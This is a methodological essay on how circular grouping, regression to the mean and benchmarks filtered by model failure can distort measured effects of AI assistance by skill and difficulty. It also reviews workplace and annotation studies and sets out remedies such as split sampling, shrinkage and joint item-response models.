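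A difference in committee size can also make the effect of AI assistance appear to depend on difficulty. Suppose that AI assistance does nothing, and that seven people vote on each yes-or-no question in the unassisted arm but only three in the assisted arm. On an easy question that each person has a 60% chance of getting right, the majority is right 71.0% of the time with seven voters and 64.8% with three. On a hard, misleading question that each person has a 40% chance of getting right, the figures are 29.0% and 35.2%. The AI would appear to lower accuracy by about 6 points on the easy question and raise it by about 6 on the hard one. Better difficulty bands would not remove this error, because it occurs even if researchers know the true difficulty of every question.

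The second mistake was in the program that read the answers. Questions about cultural knowledge asked for four true-or-false judgements, and the program discarded answers such as "1. TRUE" because it expected a colon after the number. This lost 25.8% of the answers in the unassisted arm but only 0.08% in the arm with the divided task, where the interface controlled what people could enter. The lost answers accounted for most of the divided task's apparent advantage on the dataset. A more flexible program recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 answers.

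### Is this kind of grouping circular?

Grouping items by the AI's answers doesn't reuse people's answers. An unlucky human answer can't move an item into the group that the AI got wrong, so this grouping doesn't create the false gain that difficulty bands do. In the worked example, experts might do worse on the items that the AI fails, but within each group their accuracy would be the same in both arms, so the measured effect would be zero.

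The AI answers used for grouping must also be the same for both arms. In the divided task, the AI's final answer depended partly on what people had entered, so grouping items by that answer could have let annotators change which items counted as AI mistakes. Shi and colleagues instead used the most common of five answers that the AI had given on its own.

A drawback of this choice is that the AI's separate answer may differ from the advice people saw. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, a small model gave differing verdicts on 37.9% of the items over five attempts. Sonnet and Gemini could also search the web when they answered the two factual datasets on their own, but not when they assisted people.

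Suppose an AI answers 1,000 items. It always gets 500 right and 200 wrong, and it has a 50% chance on each of the other 300, so its expected accuracy is 65%. On one run it should fail about 350 items, including the 200 it always gets wrong and about 150 that it gets wrong by chance.

If the same AI tries those 350 items again, it should get 75 right, or 21.4%. On the 650 items it got right the first time, its accuracy should fall to 88.5%. The AI hasn't changed, and its overall accuracy is still 65%. This is the same regression to the mean, now in the AI's scores instead of people's. Saying that people "beat" the AI on the items it failed is therefore misleading, because the AI's score there is zero by definition and even a weak annotator will get some of them right.

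The error shrinks if researchers keep only the items that the AI fails repeatedly.

| Runs that the AI must fail | Items kept | AI's expected accuracy on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 21.4% |
| 2 | 275 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 209 | 2.2% |

The extra runs also change the group to one that contains almost only items the AI can't do, since it must fail an item in all five runs. Items it sometimes gets right move to the other group.

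Random variation in the AI's answers can also make the AI's measured effect on people smaller. Suppose that right advice raises people's accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If researchers group the 1,000 items by the exact answer that people saw, they will find those two effects. If they group by one run and show people the answer from another, 21.4% of the "wrong" items will come with right advice, and 11.5% of the "right" items with wrong advice. The measured effects then shrink to a loss of 13.6 points on "wrong" items and a gain of 6.5 points on "right" items. The groups in Shi and colleagues' study may have the same weakness, so the losses of 14 to 16 points that they found could understate the harm from bad advice.

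### Benchmarks chosen because models fail them

The same problem can enter a human-AI study through its questions, since many benchmarks keep only questions that AI models failed. One such benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, supplied 147 of the items that Xu and colleagues used. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each proposed question on several leading models. A question went on to expert review only if the models couldn't solve it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and 2,500 made up the final exam.

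Models available before the exam's release still scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on it. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The rule for multiple-choice questions probably also contributed, because it allowed a question to pass even if one model had answered it correctly.

A model that helped to screen the questions is at a disadvantage when it is tested on those that remain. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one model at a time to filter the easy items out of four test sets, then tested 18 older language models on the rest. Filtering with strong models lowered nearly all the models' scores. On one test set, most models had scored 80–90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The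 drop was particularly large for the model used to filter, and the ranking of the others depended on which model that was.

If the AI assistant in a study on such questions was also one of the screening models, the study would understate what the assistant can usually do. People who followed its advice would do worse than they would on ordinary questions of the same subject and level. The scores of people working alone would not have this bias, so the comparison would favour them.

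Some recent benchmarks use milder or better-tested filters. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question only if two named models both answer it correctly. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a set of research questions that require calculation, repeated its difficulty filter with a second, weaker model, which would have kept 78.8% of the questions that the first filter kept. The other fifth were apparently hard only for the first model, or hard by chance.

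Selection can also raise scores. *FUSE* (2026), a study of ways to choose the best of 50 AI answers, removed the questions from Humanity's Last Exam for which none of the answers was correct. This was sensible, because no method can choose a correct answer from a set that has none. But the 52.1% accuracy of a single answer on the remaining 649 questions is a poor guide to accuracy on the full exam.

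Selecting questions that the AI fails also collects faulty questions, as a hard difficulty band does. Expert reviewers then have to find them, and on Humanity's Last Exam they missed some. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), researchers checked and revised the exam, and eight models then scored 7–10 points higher on average. The gain was 30–40 points on the questions that had a faulty statement or answer.

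Wrong answer keys matter even more when researchers group questions by the AI's correctness, because some of the AI's right answers are then counted as wrong. When an annotator accepts one of these answers, the researchers record overreliance. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be accurate. But even if only 5% of keys were wrong, and Sonnet gave the true answer on all of those items, they would make up about 14% of the items Sonnet "got wrong". Part of the measured fall in accuracy on those items could then come from people accepting good advice.

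## Does AI assistance help weaker annotators and harder questions most?

Many studies report that AI helps weaker people and harder questions most. Circular grouping can produce this pattern even when the AI has no effect, but unequal gains also appear in studies that avoid it. Two common causes are the scale on which researchers measure success and people's habit of copying the AI's answers. Neither requires the AI to be especially good at helping weak annotators or at answering hard questions.

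### The same help on different scales

Suppose an AI raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.8 on every item, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. In the Rasch model, this is like giving every annotator an extra 0.8 units of skill, so the AI helps equally everywhere on the log-odds scale, but not on other scales.

| Success rate alone | With AI | Gain in points | Increase in right answers | Reduction in wrong answers |
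|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28% | 13 | 88% | 16% |
| 50% | 69% | 19 | 38% | 38% |
| 85% | 93% | 8 | 9% | 51% |

In percentage points, items of medium difficulty gain most, and hard items gain more than easy ones. The relative increase in right answers is almost ten times as large for hard items as for easy ones, but the relative reduction in wrong answers is about three times as large for easy items as for hard ones.

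The small gain in the last row is a ceiling effect, because people who are already right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit an employer who wants to know how many more cases staff will get right, while the proportional reduction in wrong answers matters more if each mistake is dangerous. Changing the scale can change which group gains more, but it can't turn a gain into a loss, so if an AI helps one group and harms another, the difference will appear on every scale.

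Suppose the AI in the worked example adds 0.8 to the log-odds of success on every item instead of having no effect. The table gives the measured effects in percentage points for two ways of sorting the items.

| Answers used to form the bands | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate panel of four experts | +16.5 | +17.1 | +13.4 |
| Unassisted arm's own answers | +33.8 | +17.1 | −3.9 |

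The differences in the first row are real but exist only because the researchers measure in percentage points. The second row also contains the false gain and false loss of 17.3 points, which make an AI that helps on every item look harmful on easy items.

Percentages can also mislead when output has no upper limit, as with the number of problems someone solves in an hour. In the economic model in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026), AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, because a novice and an expert who make the same request get equally good drafts. If it adds half a unit, a worker who produced one unit gains 50% and a worker who produced three gains 17%, but the gap between them is still two units.

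### Gains from copying

People can also gain unequally because they adopt the AI's answers. Suppose someone is right with probability p alone and the AI is right with probability A. With probability c, the person gives the AI's answer instead of their own, without considering which is better. Their success rate with the AI is then cA + (1 − c)p, and subtracting p gives

gain = c(A − p)

If the AI is right 80% of the time and people adopt half of its answers, someone who is right 50% of the time without help gains 15 percentage points. Someone at 70% gains 5 points, and someone at 90% loses 5. The weakest person gains most without learning anything or using any judgement.

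Copying also shrinks the gap between any two people to 1 − c of its original size, so the 20-point gap between the first two people becomes 10 points. If everyone copied every AI answer, they would all perform as well as the AI.

Copying the AI's answers helps people most on the questions where its accuracy exceeds theirs by the most, and these need not be the hardest questions. Suppose people get 30% of the hard questions and 80% of the easy ones right, while the AI gets 40% and 95%. If people adopt half of the AI's answers, they gain 5 percentage points on the hard questions and 7.5 on the easy ones.

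Researchers can distinguish copying from learning by testing people again without the AI, because only gains from learning should remain.

### Customer-service agents

The best-known workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), a study of 5,172 customer support agents for a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during customer chats. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average.

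The researchers ranked agents by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, and averaged the rankings over three months. They then divided the agents into fifths based on each agent's average just before getting the assistant. The weakest fifth gained 0.5 resolutions per hour, or 36%. The strongest fifth showed no significant change in resolutions per hour, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

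This grouping is probably partly circular. The effect of the assistant is the change in an agent's productivity after getting it, compared with the change among other agents, and the months used to rank agents appear to be among the "before" months. But the resulting error should be much smaller than in the worked example, because a full-time agent who resolves two problems an hour resolves hundreds a month.

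Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasoned that regression to the mean would make the strongest third of agents less productive after the assistant arrived, but they found that productivity rose in all three thirds. However, this check can detect regression only if it is larger than the assistant's real benefit. If the assistant raised everyone's productivity by 15%, and regression added 10 points for the weakest agents and subtracted 10 for the strongest, measured productivity would still rise by 25% for the weakest and 5% for the strongest.

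A second grouping, by how long agents had been in the job when the assistant was introduced, avoids the problem because a bad month doesn't change how long someone has worked there. After adjusting for skill rank, agents with less than a month of experience gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. Agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those who never had it needed eight to ten months. Circular grouping can't account for any of this, but other differences between agents may account for part of it, because managers decided who got the assistant and when.

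The results also fit copying better than Chen and Meng's model, in which AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. Chen and Meng cite the large percentage gain among the weakest agents and the lack of one among the strongest as evidence for their model. But under that model, the strongest agents would also have gained about 0.5 resolutions per hour, which would be a smaller percentage of their output but not zero. Copying predicts little or no gain for people whose work is already about as good as the AI's suggestions.

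Agents followed an average of 38% of the suggestions. The 20% of agents who followed the most in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for the 20% who followed the fewest. Copying would produce this difference, although agents who expected to benefit may also have been more willing to follow the advice. During software outages, agents still resolved more problems without the assistant than before they first got it, especially those who had followed it closely. Copying can't explain this, so they had apparently learned something.

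Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared types of problem by how common they were, which doesn't depend on whether an agent solved them. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle the common ones, and the system had too few examples of the rarest ones to help much. If rarity is a rough measure of difficulty, the assistant helped most with problems of medium difficulty.

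*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI assistance disrupted the work of the best agents, although it improved customers' experience of the chats. This supports the pattern only if the researchers identified the top performers from earlier data and compared them with equally strong agents who had no AI.

### The consultants' 43% and 17%

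The most widely quoted figures on AI and skill come from the experiment with management consultants. With GPT-4, consultants in the lower half by skill improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. According to the abstract of the 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, these are gains "compared to their own scores".

The earlier scores came from the same assessment task that the researchers used to form the halves, and the comparison includes only consultants who had GPT-4. The figures are therefore circular, so the lower half's gain is too high and the upper half's is too low. The tasks also differed, as consultants spent 30 minutes on an idea for a new drink in the assessment and 90 minutes on an idea for a new shoe in the main task.

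In the published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants who scored one point higher on the assessment scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main task, after adjustment for study arm. Assessment scores therefore predicted main-task scores poorly, so regression to the mean, and the error it causes, could be large.

Mollick, a co-author of the study, reports in *everyone is above average* that the gap between the two halves shrank from 22% to 4% once the consultants used GPT-4. If the figure of 0.17 also holds for consultants without AI, their gap would also have shrunk from 22% to about 4%. This calculation is rough because the 0.17 comes from all the arms combined and the researchers had the answers regraded for the published version. Still, it shows that regression alone could plausibly account for most of the narrowing.

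Existing data can settle the question, because 130 consultants did both tasks without AI. A commenter on Mollick's blog suggested splitting this control group by assessment score too, to see whether its lower half also "improved".

The published article no longer gives the 43% and 17% in its text. A summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute puts the improvements at 31% and 11%. These smaller figures come from the same kind of comparison, so they have the same problem.

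The consultants' scores varied more with GPT-4 than without it. On a ten-point scale, the standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and brief training in using it. If GPT-4 had mainly helped the weakest consultants, the scores would normally have been closer together. But it may have narrowed the existing differences in skill while creating new differences in how well people used it.

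None of this affects the estimate of the average benefit, which comes from comparing randomly assigned arms. GPT-4 raised the quality of the work by 30% without the training and by 34% with it. Copying probably contributed, since consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text tended to get better grades, according to the working paper.

A second group of consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to lead GPT-4 to the wrong recommendation. Without AI, 84% of consultants got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong option, the copying model implies that about 16% of the group with GPT-4 alone and 29% of the group with training adopted its answer. The difference between the two assisted groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but both clearly did worse than the consultants without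 AI.

When the AI is always wrong, stronger people would lose more accuracy by copying it. Someone who copies with probability c and would otherwise be right with probability p loses c × p. At the same c, someone who would certainly have been right therefore loses twice as much as someone with a 50% chance.

### Grouping people by education

In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that AI can narrow a gap between people. They gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem and randomly decided who could use an AI assistant. They grouped people by formal education, a fixed attribute, so the grouping is not circular.

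People with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it. Both groups did better with the assistant, but the less educated gained more, which closed about three quarters of the gap.

Copying the AI's work about three quarters of the time could produce the same result. In a follow-up exercise without AI, Cruces and colleagues found that the more educated group still did better. The assistant seems to have narrowed the gap in what people produced but not in what they could do alone. However, they had only one short task to learn from, whereas the customer-service agents had months.

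The experiment also covered a wider range of people than most workplace studies. Companies select their staff, so differences in skill among employees are smaller and harder to measure. The consultants, for example, were all early in their careers at a firm that accepts about 1% of applicants, and even the lower half would be highly skilled by most standards.

### When weaker people do not gain more

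In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested whether AI helps people learn. They gave 179 university students a 15-question exam on machine learning and language models, and classified those who got at least eight questions right as advanced and the rest as novices. They then randomly assigned all the students to study the subject for three days, either with ChatGPT alone or with any resources except language models.

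The exam came before the random assignment, so comparing the arms within each group is valid. Access to ChatGPT raised average scores on a second exam. Prior knowledge and university grades did not predict who gained most, but skill at using AI did, measured as the ability to write clear requests, check the answers and refine them. Students low in this skill gained little and sometimes did worse than they would have without ChatGPT.

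These results are less certain than the average effect. A 15-question exam measures knowledge imprecisely, and with 179 students the study could easily miss a moderate difference between novices and advanced learners. Most of the ways novices could use ChatGPT also gave them something extra, such as more study time, a list of topics to cover or permission to work with others. Students rated their own skill with AI in the survey, so the measure may partly reflect confidence.

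The study still differs from the workplace experiments because students couldn't copy the AI's answers during the second exam. They had only what they had learned and a single page of notes, so a weak student had to understand the material to benefit.

Otis and colleagues found the opposite of the usual pattern among small-business owners in Kenya. AI-generated advice had no effect overall, but it helped high performers and left low performers worse off, according to the published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The usual form of circular grouping can't explain this result, because it overstates the AI's benefit to weak performers. Circular grouping could produce this result only if the researchers had grouped the owners by how they performed after getting the AI.

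Business advice also differs from a finished piece of text because the owner has to decide which suggestions suit the business and then carry them out. This may be easier for an owner who already runs the business well. A weak owner who adopts advice at random could waste money on it.

The same article describes a study of law school exams by Choi and Schwarcz in which AI greatly improved the weakest students' performance and worsened that of the strongest. The false result in the worked example has the same pattern. The study's result may be real, since a strong student can score lower by copying a mediocre answer, but it is convincing only if luck in the students' earlier scores could not affect the measured change.

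### When annotators improve

If AI helps weaker people more, its benefit should shrink as people get better at a task. Jain and colleagues found this in their fact-checking study, which they ran in several waves. Unassisted annotators' accuracy on all 1,918 items rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third.

The researchers tested whether assistance helped on the 280 items where the AI had low confidence, a grouping that isn't circular. In the second wave, unassisted annotators were right 67.3% of the time on these items. Annotators who saw the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. In the third wave, unassisted annotators were right 74.1% of the time, and the same assistance no longer made a significant difference.

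The annotators in the third wave were more accurate and had less to gain from AI assistance. Practice is a plausible explanation for their accuracy, since the wave was open to everyone who had taken part before, and some annotators had also done similar work for other teams. But people chose whether to come back, and those who were good at the task may have been more likely to return.

The benefit in the second wave may also have been partly luck. Showing only the evidence was the best of nine kinds of assistance, and the only one that beat the unassisted arm by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one would look this good. The best of the nine will also tend to do less well when tested again, because regression to the mean applies to kinds of assistance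 as well as to people.

But people using the evidence did not become less accurate. When the researchers repeated the arm with evidence between the second and third waves, accuracy was 75.1%. The repeat had no new unassisted arm, so it can't confirm the size of the benefit, but it suggests that the benefit disappeared mainly because unassisted annotators caught up.

Effort may matter as well as skill. Jain and colleagues also offered some annotators a bonus for accuracy. Among them, the advantage of seeing the evidence was 3.5 points instead of 6 and was no longer statistically significant, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Still, an AI that searches the web for people may be most useful to those who would not otherwise search very hard.

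In the third wave, showing annotators everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 items from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these items, so annotators who adopted its verdict 30% of the time would lose about four points, which matches the result. Copying fits the second wave less well. It would have lowered accuracy by about two points, but annotators who saw the full output did slightly better than those without it, though not significantly.

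### How the task affects who gains

Among the studies with safe groupings, weaker people gained most clearly on tasks where the AI wrote something they could use directly. Less educated adults could use the AI's solution to a business problem, and new support agents could send its replies to customers. The AI's work was probably better than what either group would have produced alone, and closer to what more skilled people could already do.

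The advantage for weaker people is much less clear when they have to learn from the AI or combine its advice with their own judgement. The students' prior knowledge did not predict how much they gained. The radiologists had to weigh the AI's probabilities against their own reading of an X-ray, and the weaker ones gained at most slightly more than the stronger ones, although there was little average benefit.

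The circular results may still be right about the direction. The weakest support agents probably did gain more than the strongest, since the results by experience agree with the results by skill. The consultants' figures have no such support. GPT-4 may have helped the lower half more, but the 43% and 17% don't establish whether it did, or by how much.

The evidence that AI helps most on harder questions is weaker. The support agents gained most on moderately rare problems, not on the rarest ones. The consultants' business case was easy for people (84% solved it without AI), yet GPT-4 made them worse at it. As in the studies by Shi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, much depended on whether the AI was right. A question's difficulty for people is therefore a poor predictor of how much AI will help, unless researchers also know how well the AI does on that question.

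## How can a study measure effects by group without circularity?

Circular grouping creates a false gain because the same luck affects both which group an item or annotator joins and the measured effect. Researchers can prevent this by using one set of answers to form the groups and another to measure the effect, or by reusing the same answers and correcting for the luck with a statistical model. Separate answers are safer because the correction works only if the model's assumptions hold.

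### A separate panel or an earlier test

A study that has not started yet can collect calibration data, meaning answers that researchers use only to form groups. For difficulty bands, the steps are:

1. Recruit a panel from the same population as the study's annotators.
2. Have several panel members answer each item without AI and without conferring.
3. Sort the items into bands, using cut points chosen beforehand.
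4. Collect the study's own answers from other people, and keep the panel's answers out of every success rate in the results.

For skill groups, a test before random assignment serves the same purpose. The test should use different items from the main study, because annotators may remember items they have already seen.

Adding experts to the panel soon brings little further benefit. In the worked example, the correlation between a panel's success rate and an item's true success probability is 0.71 with four experts, 0.82 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen.

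Calibration data can also come from an earlier study. According to Abadie and colleagues, medical researchers often group patients using a risk model already validated on other patients. Similarly, researchers could fit an item response model to an old set of unassisted answers and use its difficulty estimates to band the same items in a new study. The bands will be less accurate if the earlier annotators were a different kind of people from the new ones, but luck in the new annotators' answers can't affect them.

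### Split sampling

When the answers already exist, researchers can divide them instead. Each item in the worked example has four unassisted answers. For each item, the researchers pick two of the four experts at random, use only those two experts' answers to assign the item to a difficulty band, and measure unassisted success with the other two answers. They can use all four assisted answers to measure success with AI, since they didn't use those answers to assign the bands.

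| Calibrating experts who were right | Share of items | Other two experts, alone | Four experts with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 30% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 30% | 67% | 67% | 0 |

The earlier formula gives an average true success probability of 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or 33%, for items that both calibrating experts missed. Both arms now show this rate, so the false gain of 17.3 points disappears.

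If the two calibrating answers were put back into the measurement to add data, the unassisted rate on the items that both experts missed would fall to 17%, and a false gain of 17 points would return.

Split sampling sorts items less accurately because it uses two answers per item instead of four. About 19% of the items in the resulting hard band have a true success probability above 50%, compared with 16% when four experts did the sorting. Sorting errors also make the gains in the two bands look more similar than they are. With the earlier example of an AI that corrects 40% of wrong answers, the measured gains would be 26.7 points in the hard band and 13.3 in the easy one, compared with 30.7 and 9.3 under perfect sorting.

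Using some answers for calibration also reduces precision, because fewer remain to measure the effect. The table shows the trade-off in a study of 1,000 items with four unassisted and four assisted answers each. The hard band consists of the items that every calibrating expert missed. The margin of error is half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the effect in that band.

| Calibrating experts | Measuring experts | Items in hard band | True success rate | Margin of error |
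|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 40% | ±3.0 points |
| 2 | 2 | 30% | 33% | ±4.3 points |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 29% | ±6.5 points |

Using more experts for calibration picks out harder items but measures the effect on them less precisely.

Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that researchers can split either the participants or the trials. To group questions by difficulty, it makes sense to split the annotators, so that one group sets the difficulty bands and another supplies the measurements. To group annotators by skill, researchers have to split the questions instead, because each annotator needs both a skill score and a measured effect.

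Splitting the answers removes only the luck that differs between the two parts. If an annotator was tired during the unassisted session, a random split of the answers from that session leaves the effect of tiredness in both halves. The annotator then looks less skilled and seems to gain more from the AI. Calibration answers from a different day would avoid this.

### Repeated splits

The result of a single split depends on which answers the researchers happened to pick for calibration. They could also try several splits and report the one they like best. Repeating the split reduces the first problem, and fixing the number of repetitions in advance prevents the second:

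1. Divide the unassisted answers at random into a calibration part and a measurement part.
2. Form the groups from the calibration part.
3. Measure the effect in each group with the measurement part and the assisted answers.
4. Repeat these steps, for example 100 times, with a new random division each time.
5. Average the estimates for each group.

There are only six ways to choose two experts out of four, so the researchers in the worked example can use all six splits for every item. In the study of 1,000 items, this narrows the margin of error in the hard band from ±4.3 to ±3.3 points, because each unassisted answer now serves as a measurement in half of the splits. The six results are not independent, so researchers who treated them as six separate studies would greatly overstate their precision.

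Abadie and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of a job-training programme with no effect. The table shows each method's bias and root-mean-square error in dollars of earnings. Root-mean-square error measures an estimate's typical distance from the truth, including both bias and random variation.

| Method of grouping | Bias, low group | Typical error, low group | Bias, high group | Typical error, high group |
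|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +1,018 | 1,492 | −1,082 | 2,146 |
| Single split | +6 | 1,501 | +7 | 2,383 |
| Leave-one-out | −88 | 1,192 | +97 | 1,896 |
| 100 repeated splits | −3 | 1,032 | −21 | 1,751 |
| True predictions | −2 | 1,119 | −17 | 1,868 |

The single split removed the bias but added so much noise that its estimates were typically no closer to the truth than the circular ones. In the simulations based on the class-size experiment, which had more data, the single split was more accurate than the circular method. Repeated splits had the smallest error in the low and high groups of both simulations.

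They even did better than grouping people by the true predictions, which only the designer of a simulation can know. This is probably because any single grouping depends on who lands just above or below a cut point, and averaging over many slightly different groupings reduces that dependence.

Abadie and colleagues derive a formula for large samples that shows why 100 splits are enough. If a study uses half of the untreated people to form the groups and the other half to measure the effect, splitting multiplies the part of the variance that comes from untreated people's results by 1 + 1/M, where M is the number of splits. That part doubles with one split but grows by only 1% with 100.

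### Leaving one answer out

Test designers have long used a similar correction. They judge a question partly by whether the people who answer it correctly also have high total scores. The total includes the question itself, which produces some correlation automatically. On a test of 20 equally hard questions with purely random answers, each question would have an expected correlation of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with the total. Test designers therefore subtract the question from the total before they correlate the two, which reduces the expected correlation in this example to zero.

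Leave-one-out grouping applies this rule to every unassisted answer in turn. The researchers set one answer aside, band the item by the remaining answers, and compare the answer they set aside with the item's assisted answers. They repeat this for each unassisted answer, then average the comparisons within each band. In the worked example, three experts' answers set the band and the fourth expert's answer is used for the comparison. Setting aside each of the four experts' answers in turn narrows the margin of error in the last row of the earlier table from ±6.5 to ±4.9 points.

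Yu and colleagues used this method for their radiologists. For each case that a radiologist read without AI, they calculated the radiologist's average error on all the other unassisted cases and related it to the benefit of AI. They measured the benefit as the radiologist's error on the case without AI minus the error on the same case with AI. If the radiologist hadn't read that case with AI, they subtracted the radiologist's average error over all the assisted cases instead. This gave them 5,190 data points from 140 radiologists, and no data point used the same unassisted case to measure both skill and benefit.

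For groups based on a model's predictions, leaving each person out in turn could mean fitting the model hundreds of times. With an ordinary linear regression, a simple formula gives the same answer:

prediction without the person = usual prediction − h/(1 − h) × (actual result − usual prediction)

Here h is the weight of the person's own result in the usual prediction. The average weight in the job-training data is 2.5%. If a man with that weight earned $10,000 more than the model predicted, leaving him out lowers his prediction by about $256.

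Leave-one-out can fail when many scores lie exactly on a cut point, which is common when each item has few answers. For example, if items with an observed success rate of 25% or less are classed as hard, an item with one correct answer out of four is exactly on the cut. If the researchers set aside the correct answer, none of the remaining three is correct and the item stays in the hard band. If they set aside a wrong answer, the success rate rises to one in three, or 33%, and the item leaves the band.

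This is harmless as long as the item's assisted answers move with it. But if the researchers keep sorting the assisted answers by all four unassisted ones, the hard band contains different items in the two arms. In the worked example, the success rate in the band would be 32.7% with AI and 28.6% without, a false gain of 4.1 percentage points.

Abadie and colleagues found a similar failure in simulations of the class-size experiment when they predicted children's scores from only three yes-or-no traits. The predictions could take only eight values, and many children were exactly on a boundary between groups. For these children, leaving out a low score raised the prediction slightly and moved the child into the higher group, while leaving out a high score kept the child in the lower group. Leave-one-out was therefore heavily biased. The circular method had little bias here because a model with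 so few traits can't fit much of the random variation in the scores.

Leave-one-out estimates can also be biased in small studies that use many traits. Abadie and colleagues simulated a study of 200 people, using 40 traits both to predict results and to adjust the estimated effects. Leave-one-out produced a false gain of 2.5 points in the low group, a quarter of a standard deviation. With repeated splits, the bias was 0.02 points.

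### Shrinkage

Shrinkage uses every answer and corrects the unassisted success rates afterwards. The figures in these steps come from the worked example:

1. Calculate the variance of the items' observed unassisted rates, which is 0.10.
2. Estimate how much of it comes from chance. For an item with an observed rate of r from n answers, the estimate is r(1 − r)/(n − 1). The average over all items is 0.05.
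3. Subtract the chance variance from the total and divide by the total. This gives the reliability, (0.10 − 0.05)/0.10, or 0.5.
4. Pull each item's rate towards the overall average: shrunken rate = average + reliability × (observed rate − average).
5. Use the shrunken rates as the unassisted baseline in each band.

An item that all four experts missed now has a baseline of 25% instead of zero. The baseline for the whole hard band rises from 15.4% to 32.7%, which equals the assisted rate, so the false gain disappears.

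The last step is essential because shrinkage doesn't change the order of the items if they all have the same number of answers. A researcher who sorts items by their shrunken rates but then subtracts the raw rates will get the same false gain as before.

When some estimates are more precise than others, each one needs a different amount of shrinkage. Yu and colleagues used

shrunken estimate = (s² × average + v × observed) / (s² + v)

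where s is the standard error of one radiologist's estimate and v is the variance of the true values across radiologists. The formula breaks down if someone's results don't vary at all, because the estimated standard error is then zero. An item with four wrong answers has the same problem. By its own answers alone, its estimated standard error is zero and the formula would not shrink it, although it needs more correction than almost any other item. The steps above avoid this by averaging the chance variance over all items.

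Shrinkage also assumes that an item's expected true rate rises in a straight line with its observed rate. This holds exactly in the worked example but can fail when some answer keys are wrong. Suppose that experts have a 60% chance of success on 90% of the items, while the other 10% have wrong keys that nobody matches. Most items that all four experts miss then have wrong keys, and their average true rate is only 11%, but shrinkage would estimate it at 34%. An AI with no effect would appear to lower success on these items by more than 22 points, twice the false gain that shrinkage was meant to correct.

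Reliability can be used more safely with split sampling. Noise in the difficulty or skill score weakens the measured slope, and dividing the slope by the score's reliability corrects for this. In the example of an AI that corrects 40% of wrong answers, the benefit falls by 0.4 points for every one-point increase in true success probability. With two calibrating experts, the measured slope is only −0.133. The reliability of their success rate is 2/(2 + 4), or one third, and dividing by it gives −0.4 again. The standard error must also be divided by one third, so it triples.

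### A joint model

Researchers can also estimate difficulty, skill and the effect of assistance together. A joint model extends the Rasch model with an effect that can vary between people and between items:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + T × (d + u + v)

P is the chance of success, θ the skill and b the difficulty, as in the Rasch model. T is 1 if the annotator has the AI and 0 if not, so the extra part disappears without AI. d is the average effect of assistance, in log-odds. u is how much more or less than average this annotator benefits from assistance, and v is how much more or less than average assistance helps on this item.

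The model usually assumes that θ and u follow bell curves and may be correlated with each other, and it assumes the same of b and v. These two correlations show how the AI's effect varies with skill and difficulty, which is what skill groups and difficulty bands are meant to show. A negative correlation between θ and u means the AI helps weaker annotators more, and a positive correlation between b and v means it helps more on harder items. Researchers can then calculate the effect at any level of skill or difficulty without choosing cut points.

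The model avoids circular grouping because it doesn't equate an observed score with a person's true skill or an item's true difficulty. If four unassisted experts miss an item and two assisted experts solve it, the model accounts for the possibility that the first four were unlucky. Abadie and colleagues tested a simpler method that also predicts untreated results and estimates how the effect varies with them in a single step. In simulations with no effect, its estimates were centred on zero, while the circular version falsely showed larger gains for people with low predictions.

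Leaving out v can cause a different false result. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) used a model of this type for clinical trials, in which the items are symptoms on a depression scale. In its simulations, ignoring differences between items made standard errors up to 50% too small. If the treatment also worked better on some parts of the scale than on others, its benefit could wrongly appear to depend on how ill patients were at the start. Including the item effects solved both problems.

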